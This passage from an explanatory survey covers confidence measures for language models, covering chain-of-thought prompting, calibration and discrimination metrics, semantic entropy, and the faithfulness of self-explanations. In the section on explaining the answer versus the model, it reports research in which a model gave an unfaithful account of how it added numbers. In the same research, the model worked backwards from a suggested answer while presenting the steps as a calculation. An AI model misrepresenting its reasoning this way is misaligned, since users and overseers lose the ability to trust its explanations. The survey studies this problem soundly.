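# Confidence from chain-of-thought reasoning and its place in explaining large language models

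## What confidence, chains of thought and explanations are

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It can answer a question immediately or write out some reasoning first. Researchers call that reasoning a chain of thought, or chain for short. An answer can also come with a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 meant to give the chance that the answer is right. The model may write this number itself, or someone may compute it from the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens or from repeated attempts at the same question. The word "explanation" is ambiguous for language models, since it can mean an account of why an answer is right or of why the model gave it.

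People easily confuse confidence, chains of thought and explanations. A chain of thought that reads well makes its answer look right, and a high confidence score makes the chain look sound. A reader can have both impressions while knowing nothing about how the model produced the answer.

### Chains of thought

The practice of asking for a chain of thought goes back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They put a few worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, some reasoning steps and an answer, and the model imitated the pattern on a new question. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the examples in the prompt had no reasoning steps, the model answered 27. With worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of school-level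 word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models in two of the families they tested.

The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces chain-of-thought prompting back to the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, which held intermediate computations, mostly for programs. The worked examples in the prompt soon proved optional. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to make a model write a chain. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains before answering without any such prompt.

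Two of the control experiments by Wei and colleagues bear on whether a chain of thought explains anything. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which gave it extra computation without content. In the other, it wrote the chain after the answer. Neither did much better than no chain at all. So on those problems, the content of the steps helped to produce the answer when the model wrote them first. This supports treating the chain as an explanation, but a text can help to produce an answer without accurately describing everything that produced it.

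### Explaining the answer and explaining the model

Suppose someone asks a model to add 36 and 59 step by step and give its confidence in the answer. A typical reply would be "6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1. 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The answer is 95. Confidence: 99%." This fully explains why the answer is 95, and anyone who can add can check it. But if the reply is read as an explanation of how the model got the answer, it is a claim about what happened inside a neural network, and that claim could be false even though all the arithmetic is correct.

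Researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined the internal workings of a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it did this sum. They describe in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability publication, how the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated that the total was near 92. The other worked out only that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this explanation differs from the model's actual method because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without that guide.

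In that test the explanation came after the answer, so it was not strictly a chain of thought. A model that writes the carrying steps first may well use them, but this is not guaranteed. The same researchers gave the model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, and suggested a final answer. The model worked backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate value that would lead there, and presented the result as a calculation. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the chain ended at the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the internal trace matched the written steps and a wrong suggestion did not change the result. These are a few hand-picked cases, and Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts. They still show that some chains of thought match the model's internal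 computation and others are built to reach a suggested answer.

The 99% in the addition example is the model's confidence that the answer, 95, is correct. That confidence could be entirely justified even if the model's explanation about carrying the 1 was wrong. Explanation uncertainty is a separate quantity that measures how much the explanation changes when someone rewords the question or samples the model again.

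### Three ways to get a number

Stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence, is the simplest kind to obtain because the user just asks for it. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked for a score between 0 and 100 after each answer. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tried several prompts. In one, the model analyzes the problem step by step first. In another, it is shown its own answer in a fresh session and estimates how likely that answer is to be correct. These methods need access only to the model's text. However, Xiong and colleagues found that the scores were mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and suspected that the models were copying the way people talk about being sure.

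Token-probability confidence uses figures that the model produces anyway. At each position a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For an answer made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$ to a question $x$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the individual ones. Long answers therefore get tiny values, so a common fix, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses, is to take the geometric mean:

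$$c_{\text{token}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\right)$$

Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6.

Using token probabilities to measure confidence has two problems, besides the difficulty of getting access to them. First, the probabilities depend on wording as much as on truth. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word follows naturally from the last but the sentence is false. Second, a chain of thought can distort the probability of the final answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but noticed that once a chain contains a phrase like "therefore the answer should be: C", the probability of C as the final answer is heavily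 biased. That probability then mostly reflects how reliably the model repeats what it has just written.

The user needs the probabilities themselves, which the companies that run the models often withhold. Michael and colleagues could get no usable ones from OpenAI's o3 or from DeepSeek's models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message that most GPT-5 models return, which states that reasoning models do not support the feature, although GPT-5.1 did return some values. Outsiders therefore often cannot compute this kind of confidence for the models that write the longest chains.

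Consistency confidence comes from asking the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counting. If the most frequent answer $\hat{y}^*$ turns up $f^*$ times in $n$ samples, then

$$c_{\text{cons}} = \frac{f^*}{n}$$

and six matching answers out of ten give 0.6, the example in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025). Only the final answers count, so two samples agree even if they got there by quite different chains. Text access is enough, but the cost grows with every sample. Xiong and colleagues also varied the question between samples, by rephrasing it or by slipping in a misleading hint, on the theory that a model with a firm answer will stick to it.

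Other methods estimate confidence from a model's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Confidence over Time* (2026) treats these methods as a fourth family. Any estimate based on probabilities, hidden states or repeated samples, rather than on what the model writes about its own certainty, can be called internal confidence.

### Semantic entropy

Counting matching answers is easy when the answer is a number or a letter, but it fails with free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) address this in three steps in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

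1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Compute the entropy of the group sizes. If $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$, the semantic entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$.

One of their examples is a medical question about the target of the drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. If seven of ten samples gave G12C and three gave G12D, the entropy would be about 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. Higher entropy therefore means lower confidence.

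The version just described needs only the text of the answers. A fuller version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well. The grouping can go wrong. In one case, it separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, and so flagged a correct answer as unreliable. A more serious limit, which consistency confidence shares, is that the method can catch only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. A model that has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time gets an entropy of zero.

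### Judging the numbers

A confidence can be good in two largely unrelated ways. It is well calibrated if it matches the frequency of success, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number $n_m$ of answers in it:

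$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

The measure for discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

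A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the probability it really holds. Such rules are therefore useful as training targets, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes training for calibrated stated confidence as applying one.

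Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the expected calibration error is 0.15. Pairing each of the 12 right answers with each of the 8 wrong ones gives 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 24 pairs, the lower in 24, and the same in 48, so the AUROC is 0.5. A user would gain nothing by trusting the 90% answers more than the 60% ones. The model's Brier score is 0.285. Giving 60% confidence every time would improve the Brier score to 0.24 and reduce the calibration error to 0, but the confidence would still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

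A model can also rank its answers perfectly while being poorly calibrated. If a model gave 99% to its 12 right answers and 95% to its 8 wrong ones, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but its calibration error, with both values in one bin, would be about 0.37. This second model is more useful for most purposes, because a user who knows its record can correct its confidence values by rescaling them, whereas rescaling can't create a ranking if the values don't already contain one.

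Real models show both failings. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on a range of tasks and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. In a test of logical fallacies by Pawitan and Holmes, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, both now old models, gave every answer a confidence score of 100 out of 100 and got roughly a third of them wrong. A constant score always has an AUROC of 0.5. In a comparison by Xiong and colleagues, methods with access to token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.605, against 0.522 for methods without it. They call the gap narrow, and neither result is far above chance. Semantic entropy did better on the short factual questions and word problems that Farquhar and colleagues used, with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. The two studies used different datasets and models, so their figures can't be combined into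 a single ranking.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Some of its methods are tools that an analyst applies to a model from outside, while others have the model explain itself. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) include the chain of thought among these self-explanations, along with lists of the input words that mattered most and descriptions of changes to the input that would have changed the output. They call a self-explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning.

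Carrying the 1 is a plausible explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, but an unfaithful one. A faithful explanation would describe finding a total near 92 and a last digit of 5, which most people would consider a strange way to add. Plausibility is also much easier to assess than faithfulness, because readers can judge it on sight. There is usually no independent record of the model's reasoning to check an explanation against. Agarwal and colleagues argue that training also favors plausibility, because human feedback teaches models to produce explanations that people find convincing, which may come at the expense of faithful ones.

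People still had understandable reasons to take chains for explanations. A chain is in plain language, looks like a student's working, and comes before the answer, as a cause would. Wei and colleagues called it an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but added that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question. Agarwal and colleagues also write that chains give users a window into the model's thought process, although their paper's main claim is that nobody can guarantee this. OpenAI went further when it released its first reasoning models, called o1. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company as saying that the hidden chain lets it "read the mind" of the model, but only "assuming it is faithful and legible".

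OpenAI kept those chains from its users. Anthropic's developer documentation states that its models return a summary of their reasoning, never the raw chain. Anyone who treats that summary as an explanation assumes that it matches the chain and that the chain matches the model's computation.

### Four views and five questions

Researchers disagree about what confidence adds to an explanation. Some consider stating uncertainty part of explaining, because the listener needs to know how sure the model was. Others measure confidence by how often separately sampled explanations support the same answer, since an answer with more support is more likely to be right. A third approach assigns a confidence to each step of a chain so that readers can find where the reasoning is weak. Sceptics reply that a chain does not explain the model until someone has tested it, and they have set out four requirements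 for a faithful explanation.

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

- Does reasoning before answering make a model's confidence more accurate?
- Is an explanation more faithful when the model is more certain of it?
- Does stated confidence come from the written reasoning, or from somewhere else in the model?
- Does the confidence a model shows in its wording match the reasoning behind it?
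- What do people do with confidence and explanations when they get both?

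## The view that stating uncertainty is part of explaining

The first of the four views is that an explanation is incomplete unless it includes how sure the system is. This view predates chain-of-thought reasoning. Most people who held it worked on classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a fixed set of categories such as "cancer" and "no cancer", so we should ask how much of each argument applies to language models.

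### The argument

The case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of a system should help its user foresee when the system will fail.
2. The system's uncertainty carries that information.
3. So explaining an output includes saying how sure the system is of it.

Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) gave an early statement of this view in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*. They point out that reasons for a model's behaviour may not tell a user whether the model is wrong, or whether it has enough knowledge to do the task. Their running example is a model that predicts breast cancer from test results and family history. If it reports that a patient is healthy and lists the features that counted most, the doctor could see the same list whether the model's estimated chance of cancer was 1% or 40%.

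Those two cases call for different decisions. Bhatt and colleagues suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If $p$ is the probability of cancer, reporting "healthy" has an expected loss of $100p$ and reporting "cancer" has an expected loss of $1-p$. The system should therefore report cancer whenever $p$ is above 1/101, or about 1%. Nobody can apply that rule without knowing $p$, even with a good list of reasons.

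The second premise holds only if the uncertainty estimates are reliable. Bhatt and colleagues treat calibration as a precondition, because a badly calibrated estimate gives the user false information. The estimates must also distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The stated confidence of language models often does this barely better than chance, so for these models the second premise is weaker than the first.

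The conclusion also goes further than Bhatt and colleagues, who treat explainability and uncertainty as two forms of transparency and call the second "complementary" to the first. Their position is easier to defend, because the full argument relies on a broad sense of "explaining" that covers giving users whatever they need to decide how far to rely on an output. In the narrower sense, explaining means describing how the model produced the output, and a probability doesn't do that. In the earlier addition example, 99% confidence in the answer would be justified whichever method the model had used to add. The argument shows that uncertainty is useful information about an output, but gives no reason to think it reveals how the model produced that output.

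### Uncertainty as a foundation for explanations

Some researchers want to base explanations on uncertainty, rather than just add an uncertainty figure to each explanation. In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) start by dividing uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in what is being predicted, such as a coin toss, and more data of the same kind won't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data would usually reduce.

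One way to measure both is to train several models $h_1, \dots, h_z$ on the same task and compare their predictions for an input $x$. With $H$ for entropy,

$$\underbrace{H\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{z}\sum_{i} h_i(x)\Bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{z}\sum_{i} H\bigl(h_i(x)\bigr)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}$$

If two models both put the chance of cancer at 50%, the total uncertainty is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average and total stay the same, but only 0.33 is aleatoric. The other 0.37 is epistemic, because each model is fairly sure and they disagree. A doctor might respond to the first case by ordering a more reliable test, while the second suggests that the models have seen too few patients like this one, but a confidence of 50% alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

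Sokol and colleagues apply this to counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that an income 10% higher would have secured the loan. The usual method searches for the nearest input that changes the prediction, but it often finds a combination of features that no real applicant has. Requiring low epistemic uncertainty keeps the search close to real data, and requiring low aleatoric uncertainty keeps it out of regions where the categories overlap.

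They tested the idea on nine tabular datasets against four existing methods. A version that used only uncertainty was better than the other methods at finding inputs that clearly belonged to the other category. However, the changes it suggested were too large, and similar cases could get quite different suggestions. Adding an ordinary measure of distance largely fixed this and made the method competitive overall. Uncertainty alone was therefore not enough even for the type of explanation they chose to support their argument, and they accept that closeness is a separate matter.

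They also concede that reliable estimates are hard and sometimes impossible to get, and that many low-stakes uses could do without them. The second concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that every explanation needs a statement of uncertainty. The experiments also relied on ensembles of 20 small neural networks, and training 20 copies of a large language model would be prohibitively expensive.

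A more modest proposal uses uncertainty to decide which explanation to show, if any. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) withhold the explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high, reasoning that an explanation describes the model, and a model that has seen little relevant data is a poor guide to the case. When epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, they give a counterfactual, since a small change to the input is then likely to alter the output. When both are low, they list the most important features. They also count high epistemic uncertainty as an explanation, because it tells the user that the model lacked training on such cases. This is probably the best example of uncertainty explaining something, but it explains why the output might be wrong, not how the model arrived at it.

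Leaving confidence out can also make an otherwise rigorous explanation misleading. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the model's classification whatever values the other features take. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, note that this guarantee covers the category but not the model's confidence in it. The same explanation could apply to one patient the model classifies with 99% confidence and another it classifies with barely more than 50%. They propose keeping enough features in the explanation to hold the confidence above a level the user sets. In tests on boosted trees, which are classifiers that add up the outputs of many small decision trees, ordinary explanations often guaranteed far less confidence than the model had in the case being explained. Raising the guaranteed confidence made the explanations only a little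 longer.

### Explanations are uncertain too

In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) examines every pair among five goals of trustworthy AI for ways that work on one harms the other. Explainability and uncertainty create problems for each other, since explanations need their own uncertainty estimates and uncertainty itself has to be explained.

Cresswell's example of the first is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a popular tool that estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to a prediction. It works in four steps.

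1. Make many randomly altered copies of the input, called perturbations.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Fit a simple linear formula to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original.
4. Report the coefficients of the formula as the importance of the features.

If $f(z)$ is the model's output on a perturbation $z$ and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness to the original input $x$, the coefficients $\phi$ are those that minimize

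$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - \phi^{\top} z\bigr]^2$$

Since the copies are random, two runs on the same input can rank the features differently. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) found that, for one person in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, LIME's ranking with 100 perturbed copies contradicted its ranking with 2,000. They built a version of LIME that puts an interval around each coefficient. With 100 copies the intervals overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 they had narrowed enough to put the defendant's sex first. A user who saw only the first ranking, without intervals, would have had no warning that it might change. But halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many copies.

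A narrow interval still doesn't make the explanation true of the model. Slack and colleagues show that the intervals shrink toward zero as the number of perturbations grows, while any mismatch between the linear formula and the model remains. An analyst could therefore know the best linear approximation exactly and still have a poor description of what the model does. For this reason, Slack and colleagues report the mismatch separately. The same caution applies to chains of thought, because a chain that comes out the same every time could still be wrong.

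Cresswell adds that LIME does not account for the model's uncertainty. A neat explanation of an uncertain prediction can give users a false sense of confidence.

Users should also be able to find out why a model is more uncertain about some inputs than others. This can be harder than explaining a single answer. In conformal prediction, a method that Cresswell discusses at length, the system outputs a set of answers chosen so that the right one is in the set with, say, 90% probability. A larger set means more uncertainty. If the set contains both "benign" and "malignant", an explanation has to account for two incompatible answers.

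### Teaching a model to give reasons for its confidence

The main objection to this view is that a number shows users how unsure the model is but not why. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, give the example of a system that reports being 73% confident in a verdict. A fact-checker can't tell from that number whether two sources conflict or which passages to check next.

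The natural reply is to have the model explain its uncertainty in words, but that explanation may be as unfaithful as any other. The two best-developed attempts both test whether the explanation is faithful, though one test is much stronger than the other.

The older one, *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), presents a training method for language models and applies it mainly to Mistral 7B, a small open model.

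1. Take 90,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, and sample 100 chains of thought with answers for each.
2. Group the samples by similarity of meaning and keep one from each group.
3. Drop the questions with no correct sample. For the rest, turn the share of samples in the correct group into a confidence from 1 to 10.
4. Show the kept samples to GPT-4 and have it write, in one to three sentences, why the model is uncertain.
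5. Train the model to produce the correct chain and answer, then GPT-4's rationale, then the confidence.
6. Adjust the model by reinforcement learning, with the reward $R = 1 - 2(y - c)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed and then rescaled. At 90% confidence, a right answer receives 0.98 and a wrong one receives −0.62.

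The rationales seem to have improved the confidence scores. On HotpotQA, the trained model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.49 for a version trained without rationales. The pattern was similar on the five other datasets, where the version without rationales never did better than chance. The trained model was also less confident on unanswerable questions, averaging 50% against 74% on answerable ones, the widest gap of any method Xu and colleagues compared. They also report a calibration error, but their formula compares confidence with the outcome one answer at a time, so a perfectly calibrated model that was right half the time and always gave 50% would score 0.5 instead of 0.

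It is much less clear whether the rationales give the model's real reasons. The instructions to GPT-4 include a worked example about the film *Sky High*, in which the sampled answers disagree about which actress the question refers to. The example rationale names the competing actresses, which anyone can check against the samples. It also includes a first-person statement that the model is confused about voice roles and on-screen roles, which is a claim about the cause of the disagreement. That claim may be a good guess, but it is GPT-4's guess about another model, and the smaller model then learns to produce such guesses as its own. The reinforcement learning doesn't correct for this, because the reward depends only on the answer and the confidence.

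Xu and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness by giving GPT-4 a new set of sampled answers and asking it to rate how well the rationale accounted for the differences between them. On HotpotQA, the trained model averaged 8.3 out of 10, against 6.5 for the original model when asked to justify its confidence, but it scored lower than several rivals on a dataset of true-or-false questions. Two PhD students rated 200 cases and largely agreed with GPT-4's ratings. The rationales therefore tend to match the disagreement among the model's own samples, which is useful to learn from a single response. But the test can't show what caused the disagreement, or whether the rationale affected the confidence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if the sampled chains are unfaithful, the rationales may be too.

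### Tracing uncertainty to conflicting evidence

Sun and colleagues take on a narrower task and use a better test. Their system, CLUE, gives a language model a claim and two pieces of evidence, and the model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. CLUE then explains the model's uncertainty in three stages.

1. Measure the uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to the three verdicts. It ranges from 0 to about 1.10.
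2. Find the pairs of phrases, one from each of two texts, that the model links most strongly. The links come from its attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. Put the top three pairs into the prompt and ask the model for a verdict and an account of how those agreements and conflicts affect its certainty.

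A variant also reduces the model's attention to everything outside those phrases while it writes.

To test the explanations, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, then recorded how much the entropy changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. If the stated reasons are the real ones, mentions should correlate positively with the change in entropy, because explanations should mention words that shift the model's uncertainty more often than words that don't. This is a stronger test than the one for SaySelf because it changes the input and measures the effect on the model.

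When they only asked the models to explain their uncertainty, the correlation was negative in all six combinations of model and dataset, from −0.03 to −0.13, so the explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that made little difference. With CLUE the correlation became positive. It was highest, at 0.10, with the attention variant, for which four of the six results were statistically significant. Sun and colleagues interpret 0.10 as meaning that explanations mention influential words about 10 percentage points more often than uninfluential ones. At that correlation, the size of a word's effect on the model accounts for only about 1% of the variation in what the explanations mention. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, describes CLUE's explanations as more faithful than those from plain prompting, which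 is the strongest claim these results support.

The main claim of a CLUE explanation is that the model's uncertainty comes from a conflict between particular passages. Inserting a stray adjective tests that claim only loosely. A more direct test would remove the conflict and see whether the entropy fell. The models also didn't follow their instructions closely, as their explanations mentioned at most 44% of the phrase pairs they had been given.

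People's preferences give only limited support to CLUE. Twelve participants ranked three explanations for each claim, two of them from CLUE. They put one of CLUE's first for overall quality 68% of the time, when random ranking would have given 67%. CLUE did somewhat better on helpfulness, at 73%. The CLUE variant with the higher faithfulness scores ranked slightly below the other on overall quality, which fits the tension between faithfulness and plausibility that Agarwal and colleagues describe.

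Sun and colleagues acknowledge that CLUE covers only uncertainty that comes from conflicts in the evidence. This is the easier case, because both the system and the reader can point to the source of the uncertainty in the input. When a model is unsure because it never learned the relevant fact, there may be no passage to point to.

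## The view that agreement between explanations measures confidence

The second of the four views holds that a language model's confidence in an answer is justified when many independently sampled explanations support it. Similarly, a person who solves a problem in three different ways and gets the same answer each time has good reason to trust it. The explanations are chains of thought, and a chain supports an answer if it makes that answer likely. Chains can disagree for any reason, so this approach can also detect uncertainty about facts the model never learned, where CLUE may have no passage to identify.

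### Summing over chains

A model that reasons before answering can reach the same answer through many different chains. The probability that it gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is therefore a sum over every chain $e$ it might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{e} P(e \mid x)\,P(a \mid e, x)$$

A model's total probability for an answer is a sum over every chain of thought it could write. Each term multiplies the probability of writing that chain by the probability of the answer given the chain. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that this total differs from the probability the model gives the answer without reasoning. Nobody can compute the sum directly because there are too many possible chains. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes approximating it as the main challenge in measuring a language model's uncertainty.

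The simplest approximation is to sample. Likely chains turn up more often, so a plain average over $N$ sampled chains is enough:

$$P(a \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a \mid e_i, x)$$

Suppose a model writes ten chains of thought, of which six end in A and four in B. After each chain, the model gives that chain's answer a probability of 0.98 and the other answer 0.02. Sampling one chain and reading off the probability of its answer therefore gives 0.98, whether that answer is A or B. Averaging over all ten chains gives A a probability of (6 × 0.98 + 4 × 0.02)/10, or about 0.60, and B about 0.40. The 0.98 for A comes from a single chain and measures the model's confidence in A after it has argued for A.

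Michael and colleagues noticed this distortion in chains that announce their conclusion. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, tested an extreme version on 200 questions. The model answered, then reasoned and answered again over several rounds, with all its earlier text still in context. The probability of its answer reflected some real uncertainty in the first round but was close to 1 from the second round on. According to the study, an ordinary chain has a milder form of this effect, even if it never states the answer word for word.

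A high probability for the answer after one chain can even be a sign of error. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals, and it gave the answer's token probability a negative weight for all four reasoning models.

With ten samples, the average of 0.60 in the example has a standard error of about 0.15. More samples would shrink that error, but even the exact sum is only the probability that the model answers A. Treating it as the probability that A is right requires a further assumption.

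### Voting among chains

When every chain makes its own answer nearly certain, the average for an answer is almost the same as the share of chains that end in it. That share is consistency confidence. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the underlying method, self-consistency, as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), they sampled 40 chains per question, ignored the reasoning and took a majority vote on the answers.

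"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" includes a question about a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while the other put the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. On GSM8K, voting among sampled answers raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

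The assumption behind the vote is that correct chains, however varied, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. Wang and colleagues found some support for this on GSM8K, where the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy. They suggested treating a low share as a sign of low confidence. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole chain, adjusted for length, but this was no better than a plain vote because the chains had similar probabilities.

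*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes voting as the limiting case of a more general procedure, which raises each answer's total probability to some power and rescales the results. In the example above, squaring raises A's probability from 0.60 to 0.69, and the tenth power raises it to 0.98. This is a reasonable way to choose an answer, but the confidence in that answer has to be taken before sharpening, when it is 0.60 rather than 0.98.

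A chain with false reasons counts as much in a vote as a sound one. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a chain rightly concludes that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but cites slightly wrong population figures. Agreement on the answer is not evidence for those figures. Confidence measured by the share of votes also describes many runs of the model, not just the one whose chain a user reads.

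### Stable explanations

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, object to counting every sampled explanation equally, because a model may often write an explanation that reads well but explains nothing. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write explanations for correct and incorrect answers, and found that the probabilities of the text barely distinguished the two sets. Entailment scores, which measure whether an explanation follows from the question, distinguished them better. Some of the explanations for incorrect answers scored clearly lower than the rest.

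Their method, stable explanations, has four steps:

1. Sample several explanations from the model. They used five.
2. For each explanation $e_n$, ask the model whether the question entails it, and record the probability $\rho_n$ that it does.
3. Show the model the question with each explanation in turn, and record the probability of every answer option.
4. Average those probabilities, with each explanation weighted by its entailment score:

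$$\hat{P}(a \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{n} \rho_n\,P(a \mid e_n, x)}{\sum_{n} \rho_n}$$

The entailment score measures the link between the question and the explanation, while step 3 measures whether the answer follows from the explanation. Becker and Soatto want the weights to screen out explanations such as "the answer is always (a)", which makes one answer certain but has nothing to do with the question.

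Now suppose that in the earlier example the six A chains have entailment scores of 0.5 and the four B chains have scores of 0.9. The weights add up to 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.9 = 6.6, and the confidence in A is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.5 \times 0.98 + 4 \times 0.9 \times 0.02}{6.6} \approx 0.46$$

B now has 0.54, so the choice has changed to B even though most chains ended in A. Whether that is an improvement depends on the entailment scores, which come from the same model that wrote the explanations. Strict entailment is also an odd requirement, because a good explanation of a medical case usually brings in facts that the question doesn't contain.

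Becker and Soatto tested the method on five multiple-choice datasets. With GPT-4 Turbo, its average AUROC was 0.859, against 0.801 for voting with the same number of samples, though they used only 100 questions per dataset. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.800 against 0.789). Calibration didn't improve with either model, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo it was worse, with an error of 0.189 against 0.150 for voting.

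They also tested the parts of the method separately, and the entailment weights seem to contribute little. Giving every explanation the same weight lowered the average AUROC by less than 0.01 and slightly raised the AUROC on two of the five datasets. Weighting a vote by entailment scores gave an average of 0.767, worse than the plain vote. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from step 3, where an explanation that leaves the question open can divide its support between answers.

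Explanations that the model wrote before answering gave better confidence estimates on all five datasets than explanations it wrote afterwards. This fits the finding by Wei and colleagues that a chain of thought helps only when it comes before the answer.

### Counting routes to an answer

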